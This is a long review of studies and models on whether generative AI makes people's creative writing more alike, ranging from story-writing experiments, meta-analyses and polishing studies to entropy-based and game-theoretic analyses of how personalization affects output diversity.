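The percentages for similarity have a different base from those for novelty and usefulness, which are percentages of the average rating of the stories written alone. To score similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group and multiplied the cosine by 100. Among the stories written alone, the least and most typical were 8.10 points apart. The increase of 0.87 points was 10.7 percent of that gap, which doesn't mean that the stories became 10.7 percent more alike.

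Comparing the increase with the range makes sense because these scores bunch together near the top of the scale. Even the stories written without AI had an average similarity of 82.85 to an AI idea on the same topic that their writers had never seen, so a rise of 0.87 points matters more than it seems to. But the range depends only on the two most extreme stories, and one very unusual story could have made the percentage much smaller.

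The AI ideas clearly influenced the stories. When writers could get one idea, their stories were 4.29 points more similar to an AI idea than stories written alone were. The benefits went mostly to people who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task beforehand. With up to five ideas available, their stories gained about 11 percent in both novelty and usefulness, which brought them up to the level of the stronger writers' stories. The ratings of the highest scorers hardly changed.

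Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer gets better ratings by using AI, but if everyone does so, readers end up with a narrower range of stories. Their design probably made convergence more likely than it would be in ordinary use, since everyone with the same topic received ideas from the same one-line instruction to the same model. (A later version of the experiment used invented personas to vary the ideas.)

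### The average across nineteen studies

Many researchers have since run similar comparisons. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. Estimates from the same study tend to err in the same direction, so their statistical model separates differences within studies from differences between studies.

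They found that AI use made people's work more alike, but not by much. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334, which means similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random AI-assisted piece would be closer to its group than a random unassisted piece is to its own 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect.

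An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. It estimated that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, which would raise the 59 percent to 73 percent. The newer analysis is the better guide to current evidence because it includes studies published up to early 2026, but the gap between the two estimates suggests that the average depends heavily on which studies are included.

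The effect also varies by task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. Convergence was strongest in idea generation, where people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because a defined problem has fewer sensible solutions, so people rely more on the obvious ones that a chatbot suggests.

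In a few of the studies, people later did another task without AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If later studies confirm it, comparing texts written with and without AI could understate the effect, because some of the people writing without AI would already have picked up ideas from chatbots.

### Free use of a chatbot

Most people can use AI more freely than Doshi and Hauser's writers could. They can ask for a full draft, request changes and rewrite the result, and they may have a reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026) allowed for both in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one experiment, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, after up to five minutes of planning without AI. In another, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each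 group wrote alone, and the other half had a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise use however they liked.

Among people who had the chatbot, 91 percent of the story writers and 83 percent of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". But people changed them a lot. Averaged over seven embedding models, the first drafts were 43 percent more similar to one another than the submitted texts were.

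Editing didn't remove all the similarity. Jo and Raghavan made 28 comparisons between texts written with and without AI, one for each combination of seven embedding models, two tasks and two kinds of reward. In 19 of them, the AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike. In the stories, the extra similarity in wording had almost disappeared by the end, but the similarity in embeddings remained.

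The two kinds of reward changed how people used the chatbot. Half of the participants competed for bonuses for the most original texts, while the others could all earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality. Among people with the chatbot, the reward for originality made the camera pitches more diverse on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but with only fifty writers in each group, the difference could have been due to chance. Even with this reward, people using AI wrote less diverse texts than people writing alone, and the texts were of slightly lower technical quality.

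To see where the extra diversity came from, Jo and Raghavan measured how much of the chatbot's text people kept. They split each final text into short runs of words and counted the share that had appeared in the chatbot's output but not in the user's request. In the median pitch, the share was 87 percent when they rewarded quality and 67 percent when they rewarded originality. Better prompting seems to have mattered less, since story writers who competed on originality spent up to 50 percent more time on their prompts without a proportional gain in diversity.

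The stories that kept the least AI text were generally as diverse as those written without AI, though their writers had sent the chatbot almost three requests on average. This is the clearest case in these experiments of people using AI without their work converging. However, Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned only the rewards, and people chose how much AI text to keep. Those who discarded the chatbot's draft may already have had a distinctive story in mind, so the result doesn't show that anyone could restore diversity by keeping less. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so familiarity with these tools may not solve the problem either.

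### Which stage people do themselves

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled how people and AI divided the work. Each story passed through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each stage and passed the result to the next. Most chains produced three texts, a draft and two revisions. After removing suspect contributions, the researchers had 427 texts from 153 chains involving 333 people.

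Other people rated each text's creativity from 1 to 7. Diversity was the mean embedding distance between a text and those that other chains of the same type produced from the same prompt. All-human chains averaged 4.35 for creativity and 0.53 for diversity, while all-AI chains averaged 5.10 and 0.19. In one set of AI stories, for example, different chains came up with the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

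Li and colleagues then gave people one kind of stage in chains that were otherwise all AI.

| Stage done by people | Diversity of the final stories | Change in diversity from draft to final story |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Draft | 0.278 | −0.08 |
| Reviews | 0.214 | small rise, as in all-AI chains |
| Revisions | 0.401 | +0.23 |

(The text of the paper gives the 0.401 under the wrong heading, but its other results make clear that it belongs to the revisions.)

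A human plan has a lasting effect because the AI mostly keeps the elements of a story and rewords them. Li and colleagues had another model classify every change in the all-human and all-AI chains. Of the AI's contributions, 44 percent were paraphrases and another 10 percent added detail. People paraphrased less and were more likely to drop an element altogether (14 percent) or change its role in the story (8 percent). If a person plans a story without the lost daughter, the AI will probably write and polish it without bringing her back. The final text then combines a plot that other chains don't share with the kind of prose that raters liked.

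When people wrote drafts from plots the AI had chosen, their drafts were about as diverse as those the AI wrote from human plans. But the human drafts lost twice as much diversity when the AI revised them, probably because more of their variety was in the phrasing, which the AI made more uniform.

Human revisers started from very similar AI drafts and changed them drastically. No AI edited the final version, so their new plot elements were preserved, but their prose was also left as it was. These stories averaged 4.54 for creativity, the lowest of the four arrangements. Human reviewers could only give advice, which the AI seldom took. The stories they reviewed had the highest average creativity, 5.33, but were no more diverse than those from all-AI chains.

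The differences in diversity are large and clear, but the evidence on creativity is weaker. With about 24 chains of each type, the stories that people revised didn't score significantly lower than the all-AI stories once Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The stories that people planned also didn't score significantly higher than the all-human ones. The average scores fit the claim that stories keep AI-level creativity when people plan them but lose some of it when people revise them, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

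Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best balance between creativity and diversity. When they put the two on a common scale, planning came out ahead if diversity counted for 20 to 50 percent of the total, and revising did above that. At equal weights, planning and revising were practically tied, but planning needed only one person per story, while revising needed two.

The all-human chains also became less diverse, losing 0.11 between the draft and the final version. In one chain, the draft strayed from the prompt and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first experience of consciousness, which was closer to the prompt, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Any editor who brings texts back to their prompt would probably make them somewhat more alike.

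### Advice from two assistants

In those chains, people's advice barely changed what the AI wrote. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse, with AI advising and people writing. The 247 people in the analysis each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some worked alone. Others had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, which commented on the essay in no more than fifty words at a time. A third group had both models at once, in different roles. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure.

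To compare ideas instead of phrasing, Kumar and colleagues had a model extract three to five key points from each essay, then measured the embedding similarity between points from different essays on the same question. The average similarity was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Using one assistant improved essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and using two improved it by 0.23, but the difference between these gains wasn't significant.

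The study concludes that the pair of assistants preserved more diversity than the single one, but the evidence is thin. Diversity differed significantly between one assistant and none (*p* = 0.033) but not between two and none (*p* = 0.95), and the direct comparison between one and two was not significant (*p* = 0.065). After correction for the three comparisons, even the difference between one assistant and none is no longer significant.

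The experiment also can't show why a pair of assistants might help. The two assistants differed in both model and role, so the extra variety could have come from either. Adding a group with one model playing both roles would separate the two explanations. People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

The convergence was slight even with a single assistant. The assistants had instructions to offer suggestions rather than solutions, and people had to write the essays themselves. Most of Jo and Raghavan's participants, by contrast, started from a complete AI draft. That could explain much of the difference in results, though the studies also used different tasks, models and measures.

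### Polishing a finished text

When people use AI only to improve a text they have already written, their ideas can stay different while their style converges. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) studied this in experiments with texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The study covers more than 880,000 texts in total, but most of them were used to analyze trends over time, not in the experiments.

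In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 computer science abstracts, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its clarity. They scored the complexity of the writing before and after and compared how widely the scores varied. Across the study's datasets and models, the variance fell by 21 to 50 percent. Variance is in squared units, so the typical distance from the average score fell by about 11 to 29 percent.

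Each rewrite is compared with its own original, so the models must have caused the change. But the experiment measures only what happens if a writer accepts the whole rewrite. Jo and Raghavan's participants often rejected a sentence or restored a favourite phrase, which no one did here. The models were also old by the time the study appeared.

The result concerns style rather than ideas. The rewritten texts stayed very close in meaning to the originals, with an embedding similarity above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases, so a thousand polished stories could have as many different plots as before. Many readers might find the polish worth the loss of stylistic variety, especially if the originals were hard to follow.

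Sourati and colleagues are more concerned about what writing style reveals about the writer. Psychologists use people's word choices to study personality and look for signs of depression, and marketers use them to tailor messages. Rewriting a text with AI can preserve its meaning but weaken this evidence about who wrote it. In two further studies of texts by authors with different personalities, political leanings and levels of empathy, the researchers report that rewriting strengthens patterns typical of dominant groups and suppresses others.

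Whether polishing makes texts more alike also depends on the instruction. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college under three different instructions, and used GPT-5 to score six features of each essay's structure. Revision reduced the variance in scores for cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) by 70 to 78 percent, but increased the variance in scores for the number of perspectives. For depth of argument, a simple request to improve the essay reduced the variance, while more specific instructions increased it.

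This is the best example here of AI increasing diversity, but only in a limited sense. The variance of scores measures how much essays differ in the amount of some quality. If the model added the same counterargument about rural voters to half of the essays, those essays would gain a perspective and the scores could spread out, even though the set would contain only one new idea. Lower variance can also be an improvement. When disjointed essays become easy to follow, cohesion scores bunch together because the lowest ones have risen.

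### Has published writing converged?

Experiments can show what AI does to a text, but to measure how much it has changed what people read, researchers compare work from before and after chatbots became common. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer combined the few such studies they had, which covered published essays and visual art, and found a small but significant loss of diversity.

Sourati and colleagues collected about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. The news articles dated from 2018 to November 2023, and the other texts from 2018 to November 2024. For each month, they calculated the variance of writing complexity and used a detection program to estimate the share of texts that AI had written. In all three collections, variance began to fall, or fell faster, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

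They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict a second series beyond what the second's own past predicts. The AI share helped predict the variance in abstracts and Reddit stories, but not in news.

The timing is consistent with AI making writing more uniform, but other explanations are possible for each collection. The variance in abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, although it then fell nearly three times as fast. The Reddit test predicted each month from the previous twenty, when ChatGPT had been available for only twenty-four. The variance in news articles dropped sharply as soon as ChatGPT was released, which is suspiciously early because reporters would have needed time to adopt it. A change in who was writing, what they covered or how editors worked could also have reduced the variance.

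## Why might information about the user make outputs differ more?

If a chatbot's suggestions depended on who was asking, people's work might converge less. Whether outputs would become more varied overall depends on two quantities that information theory separates exactly.

### Within users and between them

Suppose many people give a chatbot the same task. If *p*(*y*) is the share of output *y* in the pool of everyone's outputs, the entropy of the pool in bits is

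*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

This is 0 if every output is the same and 1 if two outputs are equally common, as with the toss of a fair coin. If *U* stands for the user who received the output, then

*H*(*Y*) = *H*(*Y*|*U*) + *I*(*Y*;*U*)

*H*(*Y*|*U*) is the entropy of each user's outputs, averaged over users. The mutual information, *I*(*Y*;*U*), measures how much an output reveals about who received it. It equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each user's output probabilities and those of the whole pool, so it is never negative and is zero only if every user has the same output probabilities.

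If two users make the same number of requests, a generic assistant might give each of them answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent of the time. A personalized assistant might always give A to one user and B to the other, which would raise B's share of all answers from 10 to 50 percent.

| | Average entropy within users | Information about the user | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
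| Generic assistant | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Personalized assistant | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The effective number of different answers in the pool (2 to the power of the entropy) rises from 1.38 to 2, even though each of the two users only ever sees one answer.

*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to split the variety in a model's outputs into the part that comes from different prompts and the part the model adds itself. One example compares two sets of dog and bird pictures made by the image generator DALL·E 3. In the first set, the prompts were similar but the breeds varied. In the second, the prompts placed the same dog and bird in many scenes. The ordinary Vendi score was higher for the second set, while the conditional score was higher for the first. If a user's profile is part of the prompt, personalization can raise the ordinary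 score just as the scene descriptions did.

Their conditional score also works with a single output per prompt, because it treats similar prompts as near-repeats. That could be useful when each user has made a request only once, but the result would depend on how one measures similarity between profiles.

The profile limits how much variety personalization can add between users. If the software records only which of four age groups a person belongs to, the outputs can't carry more than 2 bits of information about the user, however many users there are. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) applies the identity to information that isn't personal, using different rewordings of one prompt.

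High mutual information isn't always a good target. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) uses it to choose prompt templates. This favours templates for which the model's answers vary across inputs but the model is confident in its answer to each input. That makes sense for questions with one right answer. If developers applied the same criterion to users, it would favour giving each person a single predictable answer.

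### When does the total rise?

Without profiles, all the entropy in the outputs is within users. Adding profiles therefore raises total entropy only if the outputs gain more information about the user than they lose in entropy within users. For example, if an assistant without profiles gives everyone A and B equally often, the total is 1 bit. If profiles then lead it to give three-quarters of users only A and the rest only B, the outputs gain 0.81 bits of information about the user but lose the 1 bit of entropy within users, so the total falls to 0.81 bits.

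If a model predicted people perfectly, information about the user would not increase the total variety of its outputs. Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, and half of the users would answer A 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent. The pool of human answers is then 60 percent A, with an entropy of 0.97 bits.

| Model | Total entropy without profiles | Total entropy with profiles |
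|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, unaltered sampling | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Perfect predictor, greedy decoding | 0 | 1 bit |

With unaltered sampling, the perfect predictor already produces the full mix of human answers, so user profiles change only who gets which answer. With greedy decoding, everyone gets A if there are no profiles, but with profiles, the half of users who prefer B get B. Personalization therefore adds the most variety when a model's default answers vary much less than its users' preferences. This is often true of today's assistants, because decoding and post-training have narrowed the range of their answers.

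### Incomes and abstracts

Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, tested whether more detailed prompts make a model's outputs vary more. They had ChatGPT predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey, using three prompts. The first gave only each person's age, race and gender, the second added occupation, and the third added income in five earlier years.

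When the prompt included only demographic details, the predicted incomes varied far less than the real ones, because people of the same age, race and gender got nearly the same prediction. The two more detailed prompts brought the spread closer to that of the real incomes, but the predictions still tended to be too close to the average.

In a second experiment, ChatGPT wrote abstracts for 2,000 scientific papers. The prompts gave it the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract, or the full original abstract with a request to refine it. Xie and Xie used embeddings to measure how similar the abstracts were to one another. The less information ChatGPT had, the more alike its abstracts were, and they came close to the diversity of the originals only when it had the full abstract.

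To explain the results, Xie and Xie split the variance of the outputs into variance between contexts and variance within them, as Anwar and colleagues did for recommender systems. When contexts are more detailed, their average outputs differ more, which increases the variance between contexts. Xie and Xie expect the variance within contexts to shrink only slightly, so that the total "tends to increase".

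The formula doesn't guarantee that total variance rises. If the answers to a general prompt were a mixture of the answers to the detailed ones, the two changes would cancel exactly, as they do for the perfect predictor. The total rose in the income experiment because the predictions had almost no variance to lose within each demographic group.

A good forecaster that knows little should also produce a narrow spread of forecasts. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the average income of people who match the description. If age, race and gender explained 10 percent of the variance in incomes, ideal forecasts would have only 10 percent of the real variance, and adding earlier incomes would raise that share. We therefore can't tell from the income experiment whether a model is too uniform or suitably cautious. This reasoning doesn't apply to a request for a story, because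 the average story isn't the best answer.

The abstracts are a better test of open-ended writing, but the extra detail was about the paper, not the person asking. In the last condition, ChatGPT was polishing text by 2,000 different sets of authors, which already varied. The experiment is good evidence that specific requests get more varied results than vague ones, but it doesn't show that adding a fact about the user, such as an occupation or a hobby, would also increase variety. Xie and Xie nevertheless recommend personalization as well as detailed prompts. The *Chinese Journal of Sociology* has accepted a version of their article, titled *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026).

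### The effort of explaining what one wants

Detailed prompts take time to write, so people may settle for less than they want. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this choice mathematically. A single number represents the version of an output that each user prefers, such as a news article with a particular political slant. These preferences follow a bell curve, and the AI is given the curve but not the user's position on it.

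The user sends a message equal to their preference plus random noise, and chooses how much noise to allow. A long prompt or several rounds of corrections would be a message with little noise. The AI then returns its best estimate of the preference:

output = κ × message + (1 − κ) × average preference

The weight κ is σ²/(σ² + *n*), where σ² is the variance of preferences and *n* is the variance of the noise. A user who shares nothing has a κ of 0 and gets the average, which Castro and colleagues call the default output.

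Users want an output close to their preference, but they also want to save effort. If σ = 1, a user whose preference is at distance *d* from the average chooses κ to minimize

(1 − κ)²*d*² + κ(1 − κ) − (λ/2) ln(1 − κ)

The three parts are the error from being pulled towards the average, the error from noise, and the effort of communicating. λ, the interaction cost, is high when the AI is hard to steer or the user is in a hurry. Conveying a preference exactly would take infinite effort, so nobody who uses the AI does it.

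Solving for the best κ gives the average output that different users receive.

| Distance of preference from the average | Distance of average output, λ = 1 | Distance of average output, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.83 |

People with common tastes accept the default because it is already close to what they want, while people with unusual tastes put more effort into explaining what they want and keep more of their individuality. The error is largest for people in between, whose preferences are just close enough to the average that they don't bother to explain them. At λ = 1, this is someone at a distance of about 0.87 from the average, who gets the same output as everyone else who shares nothing.

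When everyone uses the AI, their outputs are always less varied than their preferences, but the gap narrows as λ falls and interaction gets easier. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the share of people who accept the default from 61 to 46 percent. It also raises the variance of outputs from about 0.53 to 0.82, where 1 would match the variance of preferences. As λ approaches zero, outputs become as varied as preferences. If people can also do the task themselves with a fixed amount of effort, those with the most unusual tastes stop using the AI when explaining what they want becomes too much work, which restores some variety.

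Castro and colleagues list personalization and custom instructions as ways to lower λ. A stored profile could let Ana, the beekeeper from the earlier example, get an output that suits her without explaining herself every time. But the profile would help only if it included what she wants from the task at hand. Knowing that she keeps bees, for example, is little help in choosing the length of her cover letter.

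Jo and Raghavan's experiment fits the model reasonably well. In the model, caring more about the result has the same effect as a lower λ, and their participants kept less of the chatbot's text when they were competing on originality. But they were trying to win a bonus, which isn't quite the same as getting the AI to match their own taste.

### What the model takes for granted

Castro and colleagues assume that users know exactly what they want, that their tastes don't change, and that the AI's work is always competent. These simplifications let them show that people's outputs can converge even with a nearly ideal AI, just because users find it tiresome to explain what they want.

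A more important assumption is that the AI always returns the average of the preferences it considers plausible. An AI that instead picked one of those preferences at random would give varied answers even to people who shared nothing. Castro and colleagues expect that this would reduce homogenization but not eliminate it. In the basic version of their model, however, it would prevent any fall in variance. With random picks, the variance of the outputs is

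1 + average of κ²(*d*² − 1)

The average of *d*² is 1, so the second part can't be negative as long as people with more unusual tastes share at least as much as others. The outputs would then be at least as varied as the preferences, though often a poor match for them. In the entropy identity, this variety would be within users and carry little information about them. Real chatbots draw their answers at random, but from probabilities that often heavily favour one answer, so they fall between the two cases.

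The assumption matters even more if developers train each new AI on the outputs of the last. As the AI's estimate of the variance of preferences shrinks, it gives less weight to what users tell it. For a message with a noise variance of 1, that weight, κ, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the estimated variance drops from 1 to 0.25. Castro and colleagues prove that if there is any limit to how unusual preferences can be and everyone keeps using the AI, everyone's output eventually becomes identical at any constant λ.

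Making interaction easier can reverse this decline, but only if it happens quickly enough. Once the AI treats all users as wanting the same thing, their messages no longer affect its output, so easier interaction doesn't help. People who opt out prevent a complete collapse because their work adds variety to the next round of training data. Adding other human work can also help, especially if it is unusual. In one simulation, work from the most unusual 1 percent of people kept the variance at 0.57, compared with 0.05 for work from the half of the population closest to the average.

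The AI in this model waits for the user to volunteer information. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) instead models an assistant that decides whether to ask. The information it has determines its best response, so its outputs vary more when it asks more questions. Making the assistant fairer to different users does not always make its outputs more diverse, because a greater emphasis on fairness can lead it to ask more questions or fewer, depending on the case.

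### Writers who adapt to their assistant

People may also start to write like the assistant they use. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this process over many rounds. They describe a style as a set of shares, such as how often a writer uses each of several words or sentence patterns. Every writer has a preferred style *r* that never changes. In each round, the writer's actual style *p* moves part of the way towards a blend:

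(1 − *L*) × preferred style + *L* × assistant's style

*L* is conformity, from 0 for a writer who ignores the assistant to almost 1 for one who nearly copies it. Thejaswi and colleagues compare three kinds of assistant:

- a shared model that never changes
- a shared model that developers keep retraining on everyone's writing
- a personalized model for each writer, which learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone

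Styles eventually settle where *p* equals the blend. With a shared assistant of style *q*, that means *p* = (1 − *L*)*r* + *L**q*. If two writers *i* and *j* have the same conformity, subtracting one equation from the other removes *q*:

*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ = (1 − *L*)(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

At *L* = 0.8, writers end up with styles only a fifth as far apart as they would like. Retraining the shared model changes the style that everyone moves towards, from the one the developers first chose to the writers' own average, but it doesn't change how far apart the writers' styles end up.

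With personalization, each writer has a separate assistant, whose style settles at

*q*ᵢ = *R**p*ᵢ + (1 − *R*)*P*

where *P* is the average style of all the writers and *R* is the degree of personalization, from 0 to 1. Substituting this for *q* and collecting the terms in *p*ᵢ gives

(1 − *LR*)*p*ᵢ = (1 − *L*)*r*ᵢ + *L*(1 − *R*)*P*

Subtracting the same equation for writer *j* removes *P*:

*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ = [(1 − *L*)/(1 − *LR*)] × (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

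For example, suppose Ana always wants to write "while", Ben always wants to write "whilst", and both have a conformity of 0.8. The entropy identity then shows where the variety in their writing is.

| Personalization *R* | Gap as a share of the preferred gap | How often Ana writes "while" | Entropy within writers | Information about the writer | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |
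| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Partial personalization achieves surprisingly little because the assistant learns from writing it has already influenced. At *R* = 0.5, it restores only a sixth of the lost gap, and *R* must reach 0.75 before the writers are even half as far apart as they would like.

Personalization also doesn't change the total variety when all writers have the same conformity and count equally in the updates. Their average style then settles at the average of their preferred styles, whatever the value of *R*, so the pool of everyone's writing keeps the same entropy. Any variety that personalization adds between writers therefore reduces the variety within each writer's work by the same amount. That may not matter to Ana, who never wanted to write "whilst". It would matter more if the features were ideas and she was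 hoping for a new one, but Thejaswi and colleagues analyze only style.

The full recovery at *R* = 1 follows from the assumptions. A fully personalized assistant learns only from its own user, so its style settles at *q* = *p*. The blend then becomes *p* = (1 − *L*)*r* + *L**p*, which gives *p* = *r* for any *L* below 1, so the assistant ends up copying the writer's preferred style. The assumptions exclude an assistant that exaggerates a writer's habits or changes what the writer prefers. A real assistant could do either, and then the result might not hold.

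Thejaswi and colleagues used the same equations to simulate 100 writers who differed in conformity, with ten features of style over 200 rounds, and averaged the results of 100 runs. They measured diversity by the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, which is the mutual information that would result from pooling the two writers equally. Diversity was 0.057 at *R* = 0 and 0.171 at *R* = 1, close to the starting level of about 0.175. Even with full personalization, diversity dropped in the first few rounds because every personalized assistant started with the same style. The simulated writers were randomly generated, so these numbers aren't estimates of how much real writing would change.

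### The price of monoculture

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why writers would conform, in a version of the model with a fixed shared assistant. Each writer weighs three things: being easy to read, which has weight *b* and favours the assistant's style; staying true to their preferred style, with weight *c*; and standing out from other writers, with weight *v*. In the simplest case, where these weights are the same for everyone and *b* is more than 2*v*, a self-interested writer keeps this share of their difference from the assistant's style:

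*c*/(*b* + *c* − *v*)

The share that would be best for all the writers together is larger:

*c*/(*b* + *c* − 2*v*)

The extra *v* is there because a writer who stands out also makes everyone else more distinctive by contrast, a benefit that self-interested writers ignore. Doshi and Hauser described a similar social dilemma among people using GPT-4's story ideas.

The price of monoculture is the diversity of styles at the collective optimum divided by the diversity when writers choose for themselves, where diversity depends on squared distances between styles. If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1, writers keep a third of their differences in style, although keeping half would be best collectively, so the ratio is (1/2)²/(1/3)² = 2.25. If writers place no value on standing out (*v* = 0), the ratio is 1, and conformity is just useful standardization. The ratio can become very large when writers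 care far more about standing out than about staying true to their own style.

These formulas assume that writers differ from the assistant in unrelated ways. If two writers share a quirk and one gives it up, the other may stand out more, so conformity can sometimes benefit others. The analysis also does not address whether writers would choose personalized assistants if they could have them. Someone whose editor rewards standard prose might well prefer the shared assistant.

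## What happens when a model is given information about a real individual?

Theory can't settle whether user profiles make outputs more varied, because that depends on how much a real model changes its answers from one profile to the next. Kelley and colleagues tested this with real users, and their experiment is the basis for the claim that individual-specific priors move a model away from its average answer.

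### One task, three assistants

The 331 participants each wrote a marketing campaign of 300 to 400 words for Cultivated, a fictional startup that grows ribeye steak in a laboratory. They were American online workers, and about two thirds had expertise in marketing or product management. Everyone received the same description of the company and the same rough idea for a campaign. They worked with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and on average spent 19 minutes on the campaign and sent the assistant about six messages.

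Before the task, participants took tests of personality, mood, reasoning, emotional intelligence and attitude to learning, along with the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task. GPT-4o turned the scores into a summary of about 200 words on how the person thinks creatively. A chatbot then interviewed each person about their marketing experience and how they like to work, and GPT-4o summarized the interview in 200 to 250 words. The two summaries made up the person's profile.

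Kelley and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants:

- The generic assistant had no profile (116 people).
- The personalized assistant had the participant's own profile (114 people).
- The "partially personalized" assistant had the full profile of a different participant (101 people).

All three prompts told the assistant to ask one focused question at a time and build on the user's ideas. The two with profiles also told it to adapt to the user, for example by matching the level of detail to their expertise. For comparison, the researchers had the AI write 100 campaigns with no human involved.

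### How the creativity score works

GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of each campaign from 1 to 10, using a detailed rubric on strategy, messaging and feasibility. For the creativity score, GPT-4o listed each campaign's distinctive themes in one to three words each, such as "ethical marketing", so that differences in phrasing wouldn't count. The researchers then embedded the themes and calculated their cosine similarity to the average embedding of all the campaigns.

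The methods section defines creativity as this similarity, which would make the most typical campaign the most creative. But in the results section, low scores mean a campaign is close to the average, so the researchers must have reversed the sign. They must also have changed the scale, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and the group averages range from 31.8 to 56.5. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains the conversion. If, for example, they stretched the scores so that the most and least typical campaigns marked the two ends of the scale, the size of every difference would depend on those two campaigns.

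The score is therefore a distance from the average, so it ignores quality, and campaigns that score highly can still resemble one another.

### Did the campaigns get better?

| | Generic | Own profile | Another person's profile | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | baseline | +0.59 | +0.56 | 8 out of 10 every time |
| Average creativity | 53.7 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 31.8 |
| Creativity in the top third by quality | baseline | +20.5 | +15.5 | not applicable |

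The gain in quality is statistically clear (*p* = 0.005 for people's own profiles), but 0.59 probably overstates it. The estimate holds constant the number of messages that participants sent, and the profile itself affected that number. People whose assistant had their profile sent 2.3 fewer messages, and each message went with a quality score 0.06 points higher. Without that adjustment, the gain would be about 0.45 points. (A much larger figure in the paper, 2.4 points, is the estimate for someone with none of 21 marketing skills, but every participant had at least four.)

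Kelley and colleagues checked their judge in several ways. Personalization still improved quality when four other small models rated the campaigns (by 0.35 points on average), when three larger ones did (by 0.36), and under a different detailed rubric. The advantage disappeared when the judge rated the same texts as campaigns for a cybersecurity company or as employee performance reviews, so fluent prose alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

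They also asked 200 managers, consultants and market researchers to compare pairs from a sample of 100 campaigns. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.72 with the AI judge's, which is good evidence that the judge responds to qualities that professionals notice. But the professionals' preference for campaigns written with personalized AI was too weak to rule out chance (*p* = 0.14). The AI judge also found no significant difference when it used the short instructions written for human raters. The paper overstates the support from human raters when it says that they left its main effects unchanged. The human raters also didn't rate creativity.

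The personalized assistant also delivered the requested text more often, while the generic one asked more questions. Participants then kept more of what the personalized assistant wrote. On average, 64.5 percent of the words differed between its suggested campaign and the one people submitted, compared with 80.5 percent for the generic assistant. That could explain some of the gain in quality, since AI working alone always scored 8, a score that only the top third of participants' campaigns reached. But it's also a reason to expect less diversity, because the people who kept the least AI text in Jo and Raghavan's experiment wrote the most varied stories.

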